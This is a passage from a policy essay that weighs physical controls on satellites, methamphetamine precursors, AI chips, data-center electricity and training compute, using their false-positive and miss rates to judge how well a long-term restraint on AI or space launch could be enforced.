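Of the respondents, 995 used the export control system for space products, and 35% of those said they had lost sales to foreign competitors because of it between 2009 and 2012. The bureau added up the ranges they gave and got a total of $988 million to $2 billion. Two organizations reported losing more than $100 million each, together at least a fifth of the lower total, while most of the others reported losing less than $2 million. Chris Nelson, an analyst at the bureau, presented figures from the same survey showing that the industry's foreign sales were about $22 billion for the period. The reported losses were equal to 4.5% to 9% of foreign sales, but less than 1% of all sales, because most of the industry's revenue came from the United States.

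The bureau's 2007 study had estimated lost foreign sales at $588 million a year. The later range works out to $250 million to $500 million a year, but the drop may not be an improvement, because customers who have stopped asking no longer show up as lost sales. One small firm said foreign contractors had asked it to leave ITAR equipment out of its bids, and another described itself as "the supplier of last choice."

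The 2007 study also found that the American share of world revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. This is the most quoted figure on the subject, but it is one of the weaker ones because it has no comparison group. European manufacturers might have gained ground anyway while the telecommunications boom was collapsing.

Some of the losses came from exporters giving up sales rather than dealing with the rules. A large company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite maker because it found the rules too hard to interpret, even though the customer said the magnets were not controlled. In all, 336 respondents had avoided exporting products that ITAR covered. Among universities that used the system, 28% had changed their research spending because of export controls, compared with 9% of companies. One university said it could no longer fly student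 payloads on foreign rockets. Complying also took time and money. Licenses could add six months to a contract, and one firm split itself into two subsidiaries to keep its controlled business separate.

The main foreign customers of these organizations were in Canada, Japan, France, Britain and Germany, none of which the rules targeted. Almost every sale lost to an ally was therefore a false positive, in the terms used for AI-judged restraint.

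Foreign manufacturers responded by designing American parts out. They advertised the results as "ITAR-free," a phrase that respondents used 71 times in their answers about export controls. One very large company reported that a foreign competitor had developed an ITAR-free satellite so that customers could launch it on China's Long March rocket. The rule had driven buyers toward products that were beyond its reach, and 128 respondents said it had helped to create foreign companies or business lines that now competed with them. (Export controls on advanced chips could have the same effect.)

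Defenders of the rules can point out that the aim was to stop American engineers from helping to fix Chinese rockets and to deny China's launch industry foreign customers, not to protect sales. For several years the rules largely did both. China still put a person into orbit in 2003 and went on to build one of the world's most capable launch programs, so the rules did not prevent it from making reliable rockets. The surveys can't show whether it would have got there sooner with American help. The bureau gave respondents a list of eight harmful effects to choose from and asked nothing about technology that the rules had kept secret, so its figures measure the harms of the control but not its benefits.

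In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites and their parts back to the Commerce Department's list, but it kept a group of critical technologies on the munitions list and kept the ban on exports to China. A rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024) removed license requirements for some spacecraft used in remote sensing or in-orbit servicing when the buyer is in Australia, Canada or Britain. The Office of Space Commerce described it as one of several changes meant to keep American industry competitive while protecting national security. The control became more selective by item and destination, and no one had to judge a customer's intentions. However, the main change took fifteen years, and the competitors were already established by then.

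### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

In theory, methamphetamine is better suited to chokepoint control than pathogens or satellites. Small illegal laboratories can make the drug, but the traditional recipes start from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which few companies produce because the industrial process is large and complex. Pseudoephedrine is also an effective decongestant, so restricting it affects millions of people with colds.

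In mid-1995 the American government disrupted the supply of ingredients used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects by comparing prices, purity, hospital records and arrests before and after. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall noticeably, even though officials often blame the drug for both.

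The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests returned almost to theirs over about 18 months. The action worked so well at first because a few distributors had handled much of the supply. The quick recovery suggests that producers found other sources.

The disruption hit the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected region to compare with. It was so abrupt that a different cause is hard to imagine, but the recovery is harder to interpret because other things were changing by then. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) makes this point about the earlier work. It also describes the disruption as probably one of the largest and most abrupt in any developed country in 40 years, so an ordinary control should not be expected to do as well.

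In 1988 Congress regulated the ingredients of methamphetamine as bulk powder but not as tablets. It restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993, and in 1996 and 2000 it limited sales of large packages but exempted blister packs. According to Dobkin and colleagues, producers switched after each law to products that were still unregulated. By the early 2000s many were extracting the ingredients from ordinary cold medicine.

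The next limits applied directly to shoppers. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states capped purchases of these medicines and made shops keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most states also made buyers show identification. Federal law extended similar limits to the whole country in 2006. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with states that did not yet have one. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. They had no measurable effect on the drug's quality-adjusted price, on positive tests among workers and hospital patients, or on drug arrests. People were apparently buying methamphetamine from elsewhere, much of it from Mexico.

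In 2010, Mississippi adopted a stricter rule, requiring a doctor's prescription for pseudoephedrine. *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2014) compared Mississippi with a weighted mixture of Kentucky, Tennessee, Alaska and the District of Columbia, chosen to match Mississippi's earlier trend. In the two years after the law passed, police seized 1,209 small methamphetamine laboratories in Mississippi, 65% fewer than the 3,500 predicted by the comparison. Part of that drop might have occurred because police searched less. The price of methamphetamine did not change detectably, so the law probably had little effect on use.

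Eliminating small methamphetamine laboratories still has some value, because they explode, burn people and leave toxic waste. Cunningham and colleagues put the national cost of cleanup and injuries at about $61 million in 2005. The total social cost of methamphetamine that year was about $23 billion. On those figures, a law that eliminated every small laboratory would have removed about a quarter of 1% of the total cost.

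### What people with colds lost

Researchers studied the effects on people with colds much less. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* (Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham, 2015) was, by its own account, the first study of what limits on access to medicines cost consumers. It appeared about a decade after the states had acted. Finlay and colleagues gave 1,915 people hypothetical choices among cold medicines and used their answers to estimate the monetary cost of each kind of restriction. This method can measure annoyance that doesn't appear in sales records, though people may choose differently when they actually have a cold.

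Anderson reports in *Out-of-Sight Pretty Much Means Out-of-Stock on Grocer's Cold Meds* that sales of pseudoephedrine pills in Oklahoma fell by 16% after they moved behind the counter, and that the number of products available fell by more than a third. Sales of alternatives rose by 24%. Many of these contained phenylephrine, which manufacturers had substituted so that they could keep their products on open shelves. In 2023 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration concluded that phenylephrine does not relieve congestion when people swallow it. For nearly twenty years, then, shoppers who bought the more accessible products were often paying for a medicine that did not relieve their congestion. The magazine Reason, which opposes the restrictions, emphasizes this point and seems to be right about it.

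Estimates of the cost of a prescription requirement vary too much to rely on. CHPA, a trade association for makers of over-the-counter medicines, publicized a study that predicted $59 million in extra doctor visits in the first year. A column in Indiana's Daily Journal estimated that the requirement would cost Indiana households $16 million to $61 million a year, and employers up to another $27 million. These were forecasts, and CHPA's members stood to lose sales. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, studied Oregon and Mississippi, which had imposed the requirement, and found lower demand for the medicine but no substantial extra workload for doctors and pharmacists. It could not determine how much worse off consumers were because nobody had collected the data.

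### Where the blunter control was the weaker one

Methamphetamine controls give the clearest test of whether a blunt control is robust. The 1995 action targeted a few distributors and tripled the drug's price, while the 2004–06 laws affected every adult buying a decongestant and didn't change the price. The comparison is limited, because Mexican supply was better established by 2004 and a second raid on distributors might have failed too. But the broad laws clearly gave up precision without gaining robustness.

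| Control | Loss to legitimate users | Effect on the target | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen rules, from 2002 | Higher cost per paper, partly due to the rules | No reported thefts, 2004–2010 | Approved insiders, collection from nature |
| Satellite rules, 1999–2014 | $1 billion to $2 billion in reported lost sales, 2009–2012 | Chinese rockets lost Western customers for some years | Satellites without American parts |
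| Action against precursor suppliers, 1995 | Not measured | Price tripled, then recovered in four months | Other suppliers |
| Limits on cold medicine, 2004–2006 | Restrictions on all buyers, many moved to a drug that does not work | Fewer laboratories, no measurable change in use | Imports |

The break-even calculations assumed a chokepoint whose miss rate stayed at 1%. The miss rates of the real controls rose as people found substitutes, while their false-positive rates did not change until a legislature or an agency acted. The limits on cold medicine seem to have reduced drug use so little that, judged by that effect alone, no level of harm could have justified their false positives.

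How well each control held depended mostly on whether the people it targeted could find a substitute. A control on laboratory stocks can be very strong for smallpox, which has no other source, but is weaker for anthrax, which is also found in soil. Satellite makers could buy European electronics instead, and methamphetamine dealers could buy from Mexico. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide range of substitute ingredients as one reason synthetic drugs are harder to police than drugs made from plants. The availability of substitutes has little to do with how many legitimate users a control also stopped.

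Legitimate users often had worse substitutes than the target did. Drug producers switched suppliers and made the same product, while people with colds switched to a medicine that didn't work. Scientists who need the anthrax bacterium can't do the experiment with anything else. This is close to the worst combination for a restraint, and a launch quota could also produce it. Probe builders with decades available might assemble their craft from many small launches or build their own rockets, while an astronomer with a fixed grant would lose the telescope.

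Blunt controls can also provoke opposition that weakens them. Congress kept exempting forms of cold medicine that ordinary people bought. Traffickers quickly turned to the exempt products, according to PBS's introduction to a 2005 interview about why drug companies wanted to keep the medicine on open sale. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mississippi's legislature passed its prescription law abruptly so that pharmaceutical lobbyists would not notice in time. The satellite industry spent years documenting its losses and eventually got much of what it wanted. Astronomers, satellite operators and space agencies would oppose a control that stopped all heavy launches, and either a repeal or a badly drafted exemption would let the probe through.

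The pathogen rules depended on who the user was and which laboratory they worked in. They were the most selective of the three controls and have held up best, though partly because they faced little pressure. An estimated 1.3 million people in the United States used methamphetamine weekly in 2006, and supplying them was profitable. Very few people want anthrax, and it has almost no market. Even a weak control can look robust when few people try to get around it. Starship builders would probably put an intermediate amount of pressure on controls, since they would be few but patient and well funded.

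### How far these cases carry over

Three controls are too few to support a general rule. They are also not a random sample, because researchers studied controls that people complained about or that had good data. Controls on plutonium and highly enriched uranium are older and much stricter, and no terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon in the eighty years since the first one. Several states have made their own material in that time, so these controls have not stopped everyone. Still, their record suggests that physical restrictions can last for decades when the input is very hard to make and has no substitute. The three measured cases may therefore make such restrictions look weaker than they are.

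All three controls were also the policy of a single country, and people got around two of them through another country. A civilization that controlled launch everywhere would have no equivalent of the European satellite industry. That should make its control more robust, but the later history of methamphetamine suggests it might not be enough. When Mexico restricted imports of the same ingredients in 2008 and 2009, small American laboratories revived. The official count of laboratory incidents had fallen from about 24,000 in 2004 to 7,000 in 2007, but was back above 15,000 in 2010 (Hosier, 2013, *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?*). Groups of buyers had learned to go from shop to shop making small legal purchases. Mexican producers switched to a recipe that needs no pseudoephedrine.

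Methamphetamine became cheaper and purer while both countries were restricting the ingredient. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites government data showing that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%. *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder* reports that the share of Americans using the drug each year rose by 195% between 2010 and 2018, although some of the increase may come from a 2015 change in the national survey's questions on methamphetamine.

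The largest difference between these cases and a thousand-year long reflection is time. The strict satellite rules lasted fifteen years, and the study of pathogen research covered less than a decade after the laws changed. The reflection would last more than sixty times as long as the satellite rules. Drug producers needed only months to replace a supplier, and satellite makers needed several years to redesign a product. A hidden group might need a century to replace heavy rockets. That is a formidable obstacle by present standards, but the control would have to last ten times as long.

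## Controls on chips and electricity: who else is stopped

Chips and electricity have far more kinds of users than plague bacteria or decongestants. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which multiply large tables of numbers very quickly. Training a chatbot consists mostly of these multiplications, as do predicting how a protein folds, forecasting the weather with a neural network, and running hospital software that analyzes scans. A government can keep a GPU from a particular buyer, but an ordinary GPU that can forecast the weather can also help train a chatbot. Electricity has even more uses. A utility can measure how many megawatts a building draws, but not what the computers inside are calculating.

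### How AI computing divides by use

How many bystanders a limit on computing would affect depends on what people now use computing for. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and spending, measures the supply in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia data-center GPU. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in service at the end of 2025, or 12 million if new chips take six months to go into service instead of three. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five developers with the most computing were using, from 1.74 million for OpenAI down to 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The five estimates total about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger stock and just over half of the smaller one.

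These figures are uncertain. The 90% range for Google DeepMind, for example, runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI does not break down the rest of the world's AI computing, but suggests that much of it goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, recommender systems on shopping sites and social media, and models for biology, robotics and video.

Even the five leading developers use little of their computing to train the models they release. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on developing models and $2.7 billion on running them for users, according to press reports relayed by Epoch AI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) covers development spending at three companies. The final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of that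 spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released.

If those ratios held for all five leading developers, their final training runs would account for roughly 2% to 6% of the world's AI computing. The share may be higher, because Denain and Wu measured spending, and final runs keep chips busier than experiments do. The estimate also leaves out other developers' training runs. Even so, limiting all AI chips to stop only the largest training runs would mostly restrict other work.

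Academic scientists have very little of this computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. OpenAI's chips would equip more than 400,000 such researchers. This gap, which export controls did not cause, affects what a cap on computing would do. If a government limited the total and let the market divide it, prices would rise, and universities would have to stop buying before large companies did. A rich group with a forbidden project could also outbid astronomers. GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much.

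### American suppliers and the customers they dropped

The United States has restricted computing mainly by controlling exports. Since 1997 it has kept lists of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods, and it usually denies licenses for those on the strictest lists. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected every Chinese addition to these lists and matched the listed companies to their American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry whose customers were not on a list.

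The suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as the government intended. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and started about two-thirds fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that an unlisted customer might resell the goods to a listed one, which could make the American seller liable. These lost customers are false positives, although the government did not order the suppliers to drop them. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find enough other customers, at home or in friendly countries, to replace those they had lost.

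Around the time of each listing, the suppliers' share prices fell an average of 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to similar firms, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that the losses also reached American mutual funds that held the suppliers' shares.

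The $130 billion covers listings from 2010 to 2022, many of telecommunications and transport companies. The broad limits on advanced chips came only at the end of that period, so the figure is not the cost of restricting AI chips. It also measures what investors expected to lose, which may differ from what the economy lost. The suppliers may have regarded the damage as temporary, since they did not cut their investment noticeably. Revenue rose at foreign firms that supplied the listed Chinese companies, so some of the lost sales went to them.

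### Gamers and scientists

In October 2022 the US government began to restrict advanced chips by their performance as well as by their buyer. A performance limit applies regardless of a chip's purpose. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) lists the products that a wider limit kept out of China from October 2023. The list includes data-center chips and what is evidently the RTX 4090 (the paper misprints the name), a graphics card that Nvidia sold mainly to gamers.

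Chinese scientists probably lost more. Of the 732 Chinese organizations that Crosignani and colleagues found on the lists, 235 were universities and other institutions. In 2021 the US government listed China's main supercomputing centers, accusing them of work on nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The 2022 rules then cut them off from any chip made with American technology. But civilian scientists also use the centers' computers. Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* (2023) gives the example of Tianhe-2, once the world's fastest supercomputer, which researchers had used for work on energy, the environment and new drugs.

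It is unknown how much science the ban stopped. Analysts interviewed by Science|Business forecast serious harm within one or two years, but Chinese researchers did not answer the magazine's questions. Stockpiles would have delayed the effect. One school at Jinan University spent almost $100,000 on eight Nvidia A100 chips shortly before the ban, and lesser-known provincial universities were buying them too, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banned US AI chips in high demand at Chinese state institutes* (2022).

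Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) warned that extending export controls to cloud computing could harm AI research at American universities. The government extended them in November 2026, but only to computing rented by companies based in China and other embargoed countries, which seems to avoid most of that harm.

### The case for the controls

Defenders of the controls answer that narrower ones failed. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, told Science|Business that earlier rules had covered only military use, and that the Chinese military and universities linked to it got around them with shell companies. He added that many leading Chinese universities do AI research for the military. By his account, the government broadened the controls because buyers had lied about their purposes.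 Users can also lie to an AI system that decides which requests to refuse.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the buyers used their academic status to justify the imports. But a university's ties to the defense industry don't establish what a particular chip was for, and 56 chips would make a modest cluster for one department.

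Some economists also conclude that a country can gain from controls that hurt its own firms. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu and colleagues in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise American welfare. The gain comes from denying technology to a rival, so it depends on how well the controls work.

The evidence on whether the controls stop their intended targets is mixed. Listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign suppliers. For several years they increased their purchases of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML, until the Dutch government restricted those sales under American pressure. Smuggling is harder to measure. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, and thinks the true volume is much larger. Mint's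 *Nvidia chip row* mentions an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of servers, almost 200 times as much. With estimates so far apart, nobody can usefully estimate how often the controls fail.

### Changes to the chip rules in 2026

The government loosened and tightened the rules during 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming it would refuse licenses for certain chips bound for China and promised to consider each case, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The official in charge then pressed staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In May the bureau confirmed that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licenses. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI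 Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in enforcement before that, though officials disputed that there was one.

A much larger change took effect on November 19. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a license if the exporter knows they will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that rents more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting work among them.

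The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks buyers there might pass them on. It exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian university or a Malaysian hospital has to wait for a license because other buyers in its country might pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for some chip designers in countries that the bureau does not treat as close partners, including Israel. The location of a company's headquarters is a crude proxy for danger, as nationality is in the June order on Fable 5.

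The rule for data centers exempts commercial recommender systems, which the Commerce Department considers less dangerous. This spares many harmless users, but enforcing it requires knowing what the chips are doing. The systems that choose posts on Instagram are large transformers, the same general type of model as a chatbot, according to Epoch AI. A company that rented chips for recommendations could use them to train something else, and an inspector could not detect this from the purchase order alone. The exemption makes the control more precise, but it also makes the control depend on the customer's honesty again. The bureau is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and may still change it.

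### The Texas pause

Texas restricted electricity for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to audit every data center seeking to connect to the main grid. The regulators were to hold up the projects until the audits were finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Abbott wanted to protect the grid, the water supply and household bills. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) puts the requests from large users at 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, with about 90% of that coming from data centers.

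The order applied to all data centers, including those for cloud storage and cryptocurrency (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). It also delayed other large electricity users, which it did not mention, because the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), postponed its first joint study of large connection requests, which included theirs.

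The pause held up less than the full 474 gigawatts, because many of the projects would never have gone ahead. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT conditionally placed only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier in September and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from the study. The chairman of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the proposed demand would not come to Texas.

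In September Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centers, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Watchdog groups then noticed that the permit agency was still clearing some data center construction. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its entire automated filing system and made applicants file on paper so that staff could check each one, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. This apparently slowed down everyone who used the system, not just data center developers.

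The agency was issuing permits again by November 16, and Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites a report that one went to a $24 billion SpaceX data center. But as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid connections. ERCOT's audit findings are due on December 10, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost re-election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes stricter laws. She takes office in January, so the pause could become longer and broader.

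New York went further in July with a year-long statewide halt, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications, DCD reported.

### What the Texas exclusions let through

Abbott's order did not cover data centers that generate all their own power, or those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso. These exclusions made the pause a more precise way to protect the grid, because stopping a data center that runs on its own gas turbines, for example, would not have reduced the grid's load.

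For the same reason, the pause would have done very little to restrain computing. A company refused a grid connection could buy turbines, or build in El Paso, and train the same model. Large companies can do this more easily than a university that needs a few extra megawatts. An effective restraint would have to cover private power stations and every neighboring grid, and would then stop far more people.

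The pause did help Texas get information about data centers. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 data center companies had answered an earlier survey about their water and electricity use. After Abbott required projects to answer before they could connect, ERCOT heard from 93% of 465 projects. The two surveys asked different questions, and one counted companies while the other counted projects, but the jump is large. A temporary blanket control may therefore help collect the information that a more selective one needs, though applicants can still lie about facts that nobody inspects.

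### The precision of a computing cap

Many of these controls exempt small users. The November chip rule applies only above its threshold, and ERCOT's pause on switching on new facilities covered those of 75 megawatts or more. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 computing jobs on big clusters are forbidden, the same base rate as in the rocket example. A cap that stops every job then has a precision of 0.1%, the same as the launch ban.

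Now suppose the government exempts jobs below a certain size. Forbidden jobs tend to be large, so 90 of the 100 are above the limit, compared with only 2% of the 99,900 legitimate ones. The cap now stops 90 forbidden jobs and 1,998 legitimate ones. If the people running the forbidden jobs learn to split most of them into smaller pieces, only 20 might remain above the limit.

| Cap | Forbidden jobs stopped | Legitimate jobs stopped | Precision | Miss rate |
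|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to every job | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Exempts small jobs | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% | 10% |
| Exempts small jobs, after splitting | 20 | 1,998 | 1.0% | 80% |

The exemption spares 98% of legitimate jobs and raises precision 43-fold, but the cap still stops about 22 legitimate jobs for each forbidden one. Precision rises only because forbidden jobs are more likely to be large. If 2% of both kinds were above the limit, precision would stay at 0.1% and the cap would miss 98 of the 100 forbidden jobs. By Pollanen's formula, a forbidden job would have to be 999 times as likely as a legitimate one to exceed the limit for half of the stopped jobs to be forbidden. In this example it is 45 times as likely.

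Counting jobs rather than computing also makes the exemption look more generous than it is, because the legitimate jobs that the cap still stops are the largest, such as detailed climate simulations. If those jobs use 80% of all legitimate computing, the exemption covers only 20% of it.

### Political changes and moving thresholds

A restraint on starships would have to outlast many governments, but these controls changed within months or years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) records that the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023 and December 2024. In January 2025 the government issued a worldwide licensing system for chips, and in May a new administration announced that it would not enforce the system. The controls were then both loosened and tightened in 2026. Outside events can also influence the officials who set the limits. The November rule came a week after Nvidia's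 chief executive resigned in a scandal. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the scandal had increased concern about China renting American chips.

These reversals may exaggerate how fragile a long restraint would be. The American government wanted to stay ahead of a rival, and Texas wanted to protect its grid. Both aims compete with other priorities whenever new leaders take office. A civilization that had agreed on a long reflection would presumably support it more firmly. But many Texans wanted the pause because they lived near the noise, the water use and the new gas generators, and few people would feel a comparable benefit from preventing a probe launch.

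Technical progress would make a compute threshold hard to set even if politics remained stable. Allen noted that the US government intended to keep its performance limit constant, so that the controls would cover a growing share of chips as the technology improved. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continued, computing power equal to the 750 H100s in the November rule would cost a fourteenth as much after ten years, and after thirty years it would cost less than a single H100 does now. A fixed threshold would by then apply to small laboratories and perhaps to households. If the threshold rose with the technology, it would permit the projects it had been set to stop.

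## Design studies: whether a physical control can be made selective

A limit on chips or electricity also stops bystanders because the official who enforces it sees only a quantity. To spare them, the official needs to know more about each user's activity, such as how long a computation runs, what kind of computation it is, or what a rocket carries. A dishonest user can try to fake any of these facts, so a more selective control may be as easy to deceive as an AI system that judges requests. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several solutions to this problem and tested parts of a few.

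### Counting operations

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. For AI models, it is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that computers perform during training. The European Union's AI Act allows general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but puts extra duties on them. An American order, since revoked, also allowed models above its thresholds but required reports on those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences.

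A compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and capability as a proxy for the harm it might cause. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains the appeal. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing, and a regulator can estimate the amount beforehand and verify it afterwards. A model's prediction errors also fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises, although useful abilities appear less predictably. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, universities and small companies fall below the threshold without having to prove anything about their intentions.

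Without a compute threshold, a regulator looking for dangerous models would have to test every new one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed a bill that contained a threshold, argues that this would crush startups and waste effort on models that nobody expects to be dangerous. It recommends testing only the models above the threshold and restricting only those that the tests show to be risky. A harmless large model would be delayed a little by testing but could still go on sale.

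In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere, which sells AI models, argues that computing is an unreliable measure of a model's danger, because better data and methods can make a model more capable without more computing, and the harm a capable model does depends on where people use it. Cohere points out that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small model trained on a lot of text can also use a lot of computing.

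Reasoning training is a more serious problem for thresholds. In this later stage, a model learns to work through problems at length before it answers. Epoch AI, in an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably started from it. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the computing already spent. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics, partly because the newer model works on each problem for longer. More ordinary training would have barely changed them. The 10% is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the amount. If it is right, a threshold set 10% above GPT-4o's total would have missed o1-high as well.

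Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. In an early case, the imitator kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the computing, and most rules count only the computing used for the imitator. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a system that tries each problem many times might need only 10^24 training operations to do what would otherwise take 10^26. None of the thresholds it compares counts the computing a model uses after training. Epoch AI still expects the most capable models to come from the developers that spend most on computing, so counting training operations may work as a first filter even if it ranks models badly.

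It is also unclear where to set the compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international controls. Four of them would ban training above a limit, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations. Some specialized models in biology and chemistry need so little computing that they would fall below a threshold set for chatbots.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering assessment published in April, finds that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. A developer can understate these figures, split a training run among several cloud companies, or train a large model in private and release only a small model that imitates it. Nothing physical stops a misreported run, because the developer already has the chips.

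### A treaty with a sixteen-chip limit

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, want to enforce the count through the hardware. They think AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction, so they would set H extremely high in the expected-loss formula. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller runs.

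Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale. People could still use existing models, and the treaty makes exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars. If final training runs take only 2% to 6% of the world's AI computing, as the spending figures suggest, most of the rest could continue, but much of the experimental work at the leading companies would have to stop.

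To enforce this, governments would first have to find the chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections. They would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips in these facilities were running existing models or training new ones, at first by visiting in person and later by relying on tamper-resistant devices in the chips.

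The limit of 16 would not affect a typical academic with four GPUs, but a department with fifty H100s would have to move them to a monitored site. An owner with sixteen H100s could still pass the 10^22 line in about 18 days and the 10^24 line in about five years, assuming each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training and a training run achieves 40% of that. A five-year delay would matter a lot in a race between AI companies but very little in a long reflection.

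Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given AI ability threefold each year. After ten years at that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take about half a day on one H100. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research on more capable general AI and on anything that would undermine the monitoring. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and they hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI.

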